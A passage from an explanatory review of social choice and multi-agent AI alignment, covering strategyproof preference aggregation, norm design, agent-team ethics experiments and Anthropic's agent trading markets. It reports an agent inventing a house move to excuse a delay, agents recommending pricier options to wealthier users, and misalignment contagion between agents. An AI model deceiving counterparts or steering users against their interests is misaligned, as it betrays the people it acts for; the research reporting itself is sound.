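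*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore describes data collection as mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. There is little evidence about how often annotators try to steer a model's values. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) mentions weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain and online workers who lie about their background or experience to get better-paid tasks. These cases show that people misreport when they benefit from it, but the benefit was influence over a forecast or more money, rather than influence over a model's values.

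Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage misreporting could do. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the system learns each annotator's weights separately, in which case one annotator can ruin the result for everyone by misreporting.

Suppose 100 annotators each get a reward of 0.01 from response P and nothing from response Q, while one other annotator gets 0.01 from Q and nothing from P. Q also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, such as an unusual layout. If the one annotator who prefers Q pretends to care about this feature as much as the system allows, Q can win, and the total reward falls from 1 to 0.01. This works because the other 100 care so little that one person can claim a preference as strong as all of theirs together. If they cared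 as strongly as the system allows, a single liar couldn't outweigh them.

Preventing all manipulation can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that, in the worst case, an incentive-compatible method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare for k annotators. For example, ten annotators might each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total of 9.9, but a random dictatorship always picks someone's favourite, for a total of about 1. A duple rule could pick the second choice only if it is one of the two responses the rule allows, which is unlikely if there are many possible compromises.

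### Splitting the decision into separate questions

The theorem assumes that annotators can have any preferences over the responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by adding an assumption about the features. Their method estimates each annotator's weights and takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose three annotators give humour weights of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The median is 0.2, so the chatbot should be funny. If the third annotator claims a weight of 5, the average rises from 0.13 to 1.63, but the median stays at 0.2.

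This protects against lying only if the chatbot can adjust each feature independently. People then in effect vote separately on whether to have more or less of each feature, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. But in practice, features are often linked. An answer can't be as short as possible and also explain every detail, so someone who cares mostly about short answers could gain by pretending to dislike detail.

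Even with independent features, the method is only approximately incentive-compatible because it has to estimate the weights from noisy answers. If each annotator answers n varied questions, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best possible welfare as the numbers of annotators and answers grow. This holds only if the median weight approaches the average weight, which happens when opinions are spread symmetrically but not in general. In the earlier example of college applicants, the response about the grant was better on average, but the median student slightly preferred the one about campus life, so the method would leave out the grant no matter how many students answered.

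*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision by question instead of by feature. In its model, each question the AI system faces is a choice between two options, and a person's welfare is averaged over all questions. The system can settle each question by majority vote or by following a randomly chosen person's vote. Both rules are incentive-compatible, since voting for the option you like less on one question can't help you on another.

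They also find that ordinary training on human feedback can be incentive-compatible. This differs from the example in which A's supporters pretended to dislike B because the two results assume different uses of the reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the system keeps choosing between pairs of responses, with probabilities given by the learned reward, and that it faces the same questions as in training. Pretending to prefer C to B then makes the system give C more often in place of B, but doesn't make it give A more often. If the company instead trains the chatbot to give only the response with the highest reward, pushing B's reward below A's can change which response it gives.

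Another condition is that annotators always choose the response they prefer. If they sometimes choose the response they like less when their preference is weak, an annotator can gain influence by answering more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

Following random people can still produce very low welfare. The worst case is again when a small group cares a great deal and everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident) and chatbot responses. They didn't find it, and following random people lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare.

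This is encouraging, but the researchers inferred how strongly people cared from how consistently they chose. Someone who answers carefully will then appear to care more than someone who is tired or in a hurry. The chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, also describe each response by only 15 features, so the data could miss a small group that cares about a feature not on the list.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider maximising total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. This gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, which could encourage people to exaggerate how much a decision would harm them.

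### Checking answers and charging for influence

Honesty is easier to reward when someone can check the answers. Hao and Duan consider a navigation company that asks drivers which of two traffic reports is correct. The company averages their answers to train a language model, and later compares the answers with data from road sensors. Drivers who were right get more weight in the next round, so those who want influence have a reason to report what they believe. Compared with always listening to the most accurate driver, the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. But the method depends on checking answers later, which isn't possible for matters of taste, such as how funny a chatbot should be.

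Another approach is to charge people for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. The company maximises the groups' total value, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. For example, a group that places some value on even its least favourite response can always gain by reporting a lower value for that response.

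Sun and colleagues adapt a classic solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their participation causes others. Suppose Jonas's and Kira's ratings are values in euros. If both are honest, the robot tidies the flat. Without Kira, it would have cooked dinner, which is worth €2 more to Jonas, so Kira pays €2. Jonas pays nothing, because the robot would have tidied the flat without him too. If Jonas exaggerates to get dinner, Kira loses €7, so Jonas pays €7 for a gain of €2.

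The researchers tested this with versions of the language model Llama 2. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by reporting more extreme preferences. With payments, each group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tried. No people took part, so the test shows the incentives work as calculated, but not that real groups would understand them.

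Payments have several limits:

- They assume that a euro is worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, a rich group can buy influence that a poor group needs more.
- The company has to work out what it would have done without each group. For ten hospitals, this means ten extra training runs. It can save money by stopping these runs early or by using intermediate versions of the final model. But with early stopping, the company may end up paying some of the groups, and intermediate versions no longer strictly guarantee that honesty is best.
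- The method needs an objective that adds up the groups' values. It does not work for Nash welfare or for protecting whoever is worst off.

The company can't avoid the first problem by charging less. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common versions of the penalty, these are the lowest charges that make honesty the best strategy without ever paying a group.

Annotators are usually paid, rather than charged, for their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to payment schemes that encourage honest answers to subjective questions, even if nobody can check them. One of these, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and pays more for answers that are more common than predicted. This could discourage careless answers from annotators who mainly want the money. It is less likely to stop someone who wants to change what a chatbot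 tells millions of people, because that person may be willing to lose a few euros to do it.

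## Norms and equilibria in systems of many agents

Even if everyone reports their preferences honestly and has an agent that serves them faithfully, the agents can together produce a bad result. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* gives the example of AI agents organising medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a logistics company. All four parties want the aid to arrive, but the humanitarian organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep its costs down. If the governments control the airspace and the company controls the trucks, the humanitarian organisation's agent may have little to bargain with. The worst-hit villages could then wait longest, although no agent has disobeyed its principal.

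The paper also predicts other problems, based on research on people. Members of a group may conform to a confident leader, hide information from rivals, or leave it to someone else to object. These comparisons are a good reason to run experiments, but they don't show that AI agents will behave the same way.

One response is to choose the rules without changing the agents themselves. The host of an online marketplace, for example, usually can't inspect or retrain the agents that trade there, but it can ban some actions and charge for others. It then needs a way to tell which rules serve which values.

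### Scoring a norm

Sierra and colleagues use a person's scores for changes in the state of the world to measure how well a norm is aligned with a value. We take every path the norm allows, meaning every possible sequence of changes, and calculate

alignment = (sum of the scores of all changes on all paths) / (number of changes on all paths).

A norm's alignment with a value is the average score of a change in a world with that norm. There are usually too many paths through that world to list, so a program draws random paths of a fixed length and averages over those. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's shows which of the two fits the value better.

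Sierra and colleagues compared three norms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 6 points each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets nothing. The first norm has no tax, the second has a progressive tax that takes 3 points from anyone who gets 6 and 5 from anyone who gets 9, and the third has a flat tax of one third.

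The program sampled 20,000 ten-round games. When one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random, the progressive tax was best aligned with equality, meaning equal totals. The flat tax did no better than having no tax, because it shrinks both totals by the same proportion. For a player who used the word "equality" but cared only about their own gain, having no tax was always at least as good as the alternatives.

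### Alignment equilibrium

This calculation takes the players' behaviour as given. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) instead let each agent choose its strategy to serve its own value. They define an alignment equilibrium as a combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its alignment by changing only its own strategy. This is game theory's Nash equilibrium with alignment in place of payoffs. A combination of strategies has Pareto optimal alignment if no other combination raises one agent's alignment without lowering another's.

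Suppose Lena's agent values equality, Milo's agent values its own gain, and they play one round. The equality score is 1 − 2|x − y|/(x + y), where x and y are the two agents' points. The last column shows the points if the system fines each defector 4 points.

| Lena's agent | Milo's agent | Points (Lena, Milo) | Equality score | Points with the fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cooperates | cooperates | 6, 6 | 1 | 6, 6 |
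| cooperates | defects | 0, 9 | −1 | 0, 5 |
| defects | cooperates | 9, 0 | −1 | 5, 0 |
| defects | defects | 3, 3 | 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the fine, Milo's agent does better by defecting whatever Lena's agent does. It gets 9 points instead of 6 if Lena's agent cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 if Lena's agent defects. Lena's agent then has to defect too, because only that keeps the points equal. Mutual defection is therefore the only alignment equilibrium. It is not Pareto optimal, because if both agents cooperated, the equality score would be just as high and Milo's agent would get 6 points instead of 3.

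With the fine, Milo's agent does better by cooperating, whether Lena's agent cooperates (6 points instead of 5) or defects (0 instead of −1). Lena's agent follows, so both cooperate and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 3 points has this effect. But the fine may not help if both agents value equality. If both defect, they have an equal −1 point each, so neither has a reason to change first.

Montes and Sierra left fines and taxes to later work and simulated ten rounds of the game without them. At first, each agent cooperated at random with a fixed probability. If at least one agent valued gain, the only equilibrium was for both to always defect. If both valued equality, they report an equilibrium wherever the two agents had the same probability of cooperating. This can only be approximately right. In a single round, an agent whose partner cooperates 80% of the time will match the partner's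 choice 80% of the time if it always cooperates, but only 68% of the time if it also cooperates 80% of the time. The advantage of always cooperating is smaller over ten rounds, but it doesn't disappear.

They then let the first agent react to the previous round, for example by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move. The outcome now depended on the reacting agent's value. Both agents defected if it valued gain, but both cooperated if it valued equality, even when the other agent cared only about gain. They cooperated because tit-for-tat answers every defection with another, so an agent's strategy can deter defection as a fine would.

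The paper also lists a milder strategy as an equilibrium against a gain-seeking agent, probably by mistake. An agent with this strategy defects only after a round in which both agents defected. Once it has cooperated, it keeps cooperating whatever the other agent does, so a gain-seeking agent would do better by defecting most of the time.

### When agents react to the rules

Sierra and colleagues' calculation assumes that all changes are equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. For example, if the four outcomes in the table are equally likely, each agent gets 4.5 points on average without the fine and 2.5 with it, and the average equality score is 0 in both cases. A designer who relied on these averages would reject the fine, even though Lena's and Milo's agents each get 6 points instead of 3 once they respond to it.

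The progressive tax, by contrast, looks better than it is. After tax, two cooperators get 3 points each, the same as two defectors, while a lone defector gets 4. The tax therefore removes the benefit of mutual cooperation but leaves a reason to defect. This could not show up in the sampled games, because the players in them did not respond to the tax.

The system also has to catch the agents that break the rule. If it catches only half of all defections, a fine of 4 points takes away an average of 2 points per defection, and an agent that maximises its expected points will still defect. The fine would have to be above 6 to deter it.

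Full compliance with a norm does not make the norm good. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes between whether conduct meets the applicable requirements and what it promotes. For example, everyone could pay the progressive tax in full even if cooperating served no purpose.

### Searching for the best norms

Researchers can use a program to search for good norms instead of comparing a few by hand. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, do this for norms with adjustable numbers, such as tax rates. They simulate a society under many settings of these numbers and keep those that score best. They measure alignment as the average score of the final state, not of all the changes leading to it.

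The test society has 200 agents, who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. At each step they pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% before the system pays it out. Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax. The program chooses a tax rate and a share of the fund for each fifth of the population, ranked by wealth. It also chooses the fine for evasion and the probability of catching an evader, which can be at most 50%.

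Equality in this society means a low Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Fairness means that evaders end up in the poorest fifth. Each is scored from −1 to 1. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the better settings from a collection of candidates. The algorithm's score for each candidate came from 500 simulated runs of ten steps each.

| What the norms maximise | Equality | Fairness |
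| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no taxes or fines) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that maximise equality almost eliminate differences in wealth, but under them most of the evaders become the richest members of society. The last two rows are compromises between the two values. Multiplying the scores favours fairness, while maximising the lower score treats both values alike. Choosing between these formulas is like choosing between Nash welfare and protecting whoever is worst off, except that the formulas balance values instead of people.

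Montes and Sierra also use the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each norm contributes. A norm's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every order in which the norms could be added. The tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 gain in equality. For fairness, the payouts from the fund, the detection of evaders and the fines contribute about equally. A designer can use these values to see which norms in a set found by a computer produce its effects.

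This helps because the norms that maximise fairness are harsh in a way that the score doesn't show. They take 66% of the wealth of the richest fifth at each step and give 42% of the fund to the middle fifth. The poorest fifth gets only 2%, which keeps the evaders poor. But there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the 40 people in the poorest fifth have done nothing wrong. The definition of fairness depends only on where the evaders end up. A powerful search will find such gaps in a definition, as the boat-racing agent did.

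The simulated agents also make no decisions. Evaders go on evading however high the fine is, and everyone else always pays, even at a rate of 72%, so fines in this model can make evaders poorer without deterring anyone. Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason. To use the method, a designer would have to model how people or AI systems respond to taxes, which is probably harder than the search.

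*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) extends the search to several values at once and to groups of agents with different values. It treats each value as a separate objective, so the values don't have to be compatible, but someone still has to choose one set of norms.

### Choosing norms from a list

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, consider how a policy-maker can choose from an existing list of possible norms, each of which obliges, permits or prohibits an action. As in Lera-Leri and colleagues' work, each value has one score for doing an action and another for not doing it. An obligation promotes a value by half the difference between the two scores, and a prohibition by the same amount with the opposite sign. A permission counts as a fraction of an obligation, and the policy-maker chooses the fraction.

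In their example, agents walk along a path with litter on it, and civility counts twice as much as timeliness.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total (2 × civility + timeliness) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You must clean up litter in your way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| You must clean up all the litter you see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| You may kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The program picks the set of norms with the highest total, excluding sets in which norms contradict each other or make each other redundant. Here it picks the first norm alone. Standard optimisation software can solve such problems. Learning norms from records of behaviour may be harder. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding suitable conditional norms with deadlines from such records is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

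Serramia and colleagues applied their method to the European Values Study. For Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, the program had to permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and divorce where it is justified. It permitted both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibited both in Albania. The Czech result on adoption was close, with a score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.56 in Sweden.

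Although the example is described in terms of values, it works as an opinion poll. As in Lera-Leri and colleagues' study, the weights are the shares of religious and non-religious respondents, and the scores are each group's average opinion. The weighted scores add up to the average opinion of all respondents, so the program permits whatever people approve of on average. The result might have been different if the researchers had measured the values separately from opinions about the two actions. They present the case as an illustration, and it does not show that Albania ought to ban divorce.

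In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe another drawback of adding up scores, which they call the problem of mediocre norms. Suppose safety has a weight of 3 and convenience a weight of 1. One norm fully promotes safety, and four others, all incompatible with it, fully promote convenience. The four convenience norms score 4 in total and the safety norm scores 3, so the program leaves out the only norm that promotes the more important value.

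They prefer to rank norms by the importance of the values they promote, and then to compare sets of norms by their highest-ranked members. The safety norm would then outrank four convenience norms, but it would also outrank four hundred. Lexical order has the same drawback, so this ranking is a better choice only if the top value outweighs any amount of the others.

All these methods produce norms for a society as it is at one moment. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say a system is in equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values. Members come and go, and values and norms change, so the equilibrium doesn't last. They propose that designers keep revising the norms and also influence the members' values. The second proposal worries me more, because a designer who is allowed to change people's values can make any norm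 look well aligned.

### Experiments with language models

The agents in these models follow simple formulas. Recent experiments with language models show that groups can also go wrong when nobody has designed a conflict between their members.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examined how groups of agents settle on one of two words as a shared convention. For some pairs of words, agents with no individual preference formed groups that tended towards one of the two. Some groups agreed on the word that their members had initially disfavoured. The agents adjusted to what they remembered of earlier interactions, and this could outweigh their first inclination. The same process could settle conventions that matter more than the choice of a word, and tests of one agent at a time would not predict them.

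Agents may also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) calls this "misalignment contagion". The researchers gave models default, benevolent or malicious instructions, had them play repeated social dilemmas, and assessed their traits before and after. Their remedy steers a model with traits its instructions don't mention, such as agreeableness. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, so people using a model run by someone else could apply it.

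Instructions to behave well can backfire. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups of agents, in 16 languages and with three models. In English, alignment instructions in the prompt made the groups safer with every model, but in Japanese they made the groups less safe with one model, Llama. When the researchers tried to correct the problem by instructing some agents to act more as individuals, those agents caused the most trouble. A safety instruction that works in English therefore needs separate tests in every language and with every model it will be used with.

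*Aligning AI Teams* provides the most detailed evidence on what helps. It investigates why the teams studied by Shen and colleagues followed their ethical specifications less closely than single agents did. In one task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

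Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But greater ability doesn't always widen the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

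The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Coders responsible for one part of the program were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they often didn't see that it missed patients. Those who did see it were less likely to try to fix it. The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the models.

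| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| One coder as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Written safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The document seems instead to have made the coders more cautious about their own parts. Having other coders, separate reviewers or the manager review the code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. This fits the explanation, since each coder could easily leave a shared duty to the others.

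The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody assigned the testing and fixing at random, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the result. The language model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every finding. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. Combining a safety lead with a document still brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent in that task.

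In a third set of tests, agents were asked to write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents again scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but teams with an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command scored better than the single agent. Without such a lead, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

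These comparisons take the single agent's behaviour as the standard. That is reasonable for sepsis, where a missed case is fatal, but an owner might want a different balance when two goals conflict. On average, the teams with a safety lead and a document were even more cautious than the single agent, which could be too cautious for another task.

Someone must also have the authority to appoint a safety lead. A company can appoint one for its own team of agents. After the earthquake, the two governments and the logistics company would have to agree to let another party's agent overrule their own, and each would want to know whom that agent works for.

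## AI agents that act for individual people

Most methods for combining preferences use a central procedure that collects everyone's preferences and works out a result. The alternative is to give each person an agent and let the agents reach a decision among themselves. In the opening example, each of the four friends would brief their own agent, and the agents would negotiate over car sharing or talk it through. The friends would not need a shared assistant with a rule for weighing them against each other.

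When each person has their own agent, each agent has to learn only one person's values. It doesn't matter whether people mean the same thing by a word like "power", and nobody has to compare one person's rating of 7 with another's. But whatever the agents agree on is still a collective decision, and it depends on things that nobody chose as the basis for deciding, such as which agent argues best and which person can most easily do without an agreement.

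The second friend's agent could lack fidelity and misunderstand the friend, for example by missing that they drive badly. It could also understand the friend perfectly but lack loyalty and steer them towards something else. Or it could have both fidelity and loyalty but lose the argument to the first friend's agent, which runs on a better model. The result may then be unfair to the second friend even though each agent has done its job.

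### What an agent learns from a short chat

In December 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. In interviews that took less than ten minutes, 69 volunteers in the San Francisco office told the AI model Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent got $100 to spend, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the volunteer it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers met to exchange the goods.

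On average, participants rated the individual deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this. They were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, so other people might be less enthusiastic.

The agents didn't always know enough about their owners. One bought its owner exactly the same snowboard the owner already had. Anthropic saw this as a sign of how accurately the agent had modelled the person's preferences. The agent did get the owner's taste right, but it didn't know that the owner didn't need another snowboard. In another negotiation, over a day out with an employee's dog, an agent apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up.

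Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured fidelity more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books by interest. The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs of books.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. An agent that knew only which books most people like might also beat guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, so a longer conversation would probably have helped the participants more than better haggling.

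How closely an agent needs to match a person's preferences depends on the decision. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe using agents as a trade-off between the quality of a decision and the effort it takes. Someone may accept their third-favourite book to avoid an afternoon of haggling, but not make the same compromise on health insurance.

People could also check the result before it becomes final. *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* (Rădulescu, 2024) divides delegation into at least two phases. In the first, the agent finds out what the person wants. In the second, where the decision needs oversight, the person chooses among the solutions the agent has found. Project Deal left out the second phase, and Anthropic stresses that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way. If the buyer had glanced at the proposed deals, he or she would have stopped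 the purchase of the second snowboard. But if people have to check every deal, the agent saves them less time.

### When one side has a better agent

While the real market was running, Anthropic secretly ran three more with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

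| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
| --- | --- |
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The median price was only $12, so these differences are large. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. In the real market, people took part in five or six deals each, as buyer or seller, so a weaker agent would have cost its owner about $14 in worse prices. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

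The price advantage comes at the other party's expense. If buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel out, and the price rises by 23 cents. Everyone could pay for a better agent and end up with nearly the same prices as before. Extra deals can benefit both sides, but the better agents may have made deals that others would otherwise have made. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 195.5 across all four markets.

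People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That difference could be chance, and the survey was too small to show that people noticed nothing. But the participants saw their results from all four markets, so they were in a better position to notice than most customers, who normally wouldn't learn that another agent would have sold their bike for $65 instead of $38.

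Good instructions may not make up for a weak agent. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. For Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

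Style can still matter. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better results in an international competition between negotiating agents. Researchers at Yale have analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why. But the university's announcement, summarised in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), named neither the models nor the winner.

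*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. A well-designed auction reduces the advantage of skilled hagglers, but it doesn't help people who can't afford to bid, so it is fair only if the bidders start with similar budgets.

### Why equal agents need not give equal results

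Even if a law guaranteed everyone an equally good agent, the agents could get very different results for their owners, because some people can walk away from a deal more easily than others.

The mathematician John Nash described this formally in 1950. Let u₁ and u₂ be two people's utilities from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities if the talks fail, which we can call their fallbacks. In Nash's solution, they choose the agreement that maximises

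(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among those that leave neither of them worse off than their fallback. Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions. It leaves no possible gain unused, treats two people in identical positions identically, doesn't depend on the scales of their utilities, and stays the same if options that they wouldn't have chosen disappear. Nash welfare, the product of utilities from the example of the shared car, is the same formula with both fallbacks set to zero.

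Suppose Nora is selling a bike that is worth €80 to Otto, and the only other offer is €20. If Otto pays €p, Nora gains p − 20 compared with the other offer, and Otto gains 80 − p. The product (p − 20) × (80 − p) is highest when p = 50, halfway between the lowest price Nora would accept and the highest price Otto would pay.

| Situation | Nora's lowest price | Otto's highest price | Agreed price |
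| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora has another offer of €20 | €20 | €80 | €50 |
| Nora has another offer of €60 | €60 | €80 | €70 |
| Nora has another offer of €20, and Otto can buy an equally good bike for €40 | €20 | €40 | €30 |

The agents are equally skilled and the bike is the same in every row. The price varies by €40 only because each person's alternatives to making the deal differ from row to row.

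We can add skill by giving the two gains different exponents. If Nora's agent is better, we might maximise (p − 20)^0.6 × (80 − p)^0.4. Nora then gets 60% of the €60 they have to share, so the price is €56. The fallbacks set the range of possible prices, and skill decides where the price falls within it. Project Deal was mostly a test of skill, since everyone started with the same $100 and presumably nobody depended on selling a snowboard. When people look for a job or a flat, their fallbacks may differ much more.

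A good agent can also improve its owner's fallback. Otto's agent might find the bike for €40 by searching a thousand listings, which Otto would never have done. Agents could help people who used to accept bad deals because they had no time to look around. But searching doesn't help a tenant in a town with one landlord, or the humanitarian organisation that needs the governments' airspace after the earthquake.

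Need can weaken someone's bargaining position even if both sides have the same fallback. Suppose Nora and Otto have to divide €100, and both get nothing if they don't agree. If each values every euro equally, they split the money in half. But suppose Otto is short of money, so that the first few euros matter most, and Otto's utility is the square root of the amount. If Otto gets y euros, the product of their utilities is (100 − y) × √y, which is highest at y ≈ 33.3. Otto gets only a third, because someone who urgently needs a small amount has more to lose from holding out for a larger one.

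All this assumes that the agents know both people's true utilities. If they don't, they have the same incentive to misreport as the voters in Gibbard's theorems. In the first row of the table, Otto's agent could claim that the bike is worth only €40 to Otto, which would lower the price from €50 to €30. But if Nora's agent also claims to have another offer of €60, no price seems acceptable to both sides, and Nora and Otto lose a deal that would have helped them both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can always avoid such losses without money from an outsider, if each side's valuation is private and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile at all.

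When several agents pursue several goals, there may be no stable outcome. Rădulescu discusses games in which each agent's reward is a list of numbers, such as travel time and cost, and each user has a formula for turning the list into a utility. Suppose the formula isn't a weighted sum, for example because a user won't accept an excellent score on one number as compensation for a terrible score on the other. If users apply their formulas to each round separately, at least one Nash equilibrium always exists. If they apply them to their average travel time and cost over many rounds, there may be none, which means that whatever strategies the agents choose, at least one has a reason to change. Rădulescu concludes that strong disagreement among users can prevent a stable outcome unless the agents can negotiate or make contracts.

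### Loyalty when nobody is pushing

An agent may be disloyal because the other side pressures it, as in the calls to restaurants that *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) found in *Et Tu, Brute?* that agents can also drift from their owner's wishes without pressure from anyone.

One study tested agents on 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Depending on the test, the agent could look up this information or read the user's emails. It then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans, or 200 PhD programmes. The request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", did not indicate the user's income. Across 325,000 runs, eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users.

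The table shows how much more the recommendations cost for wealthy users than for poorer ones, for the three models the researchers examined most closely.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asks for the cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |

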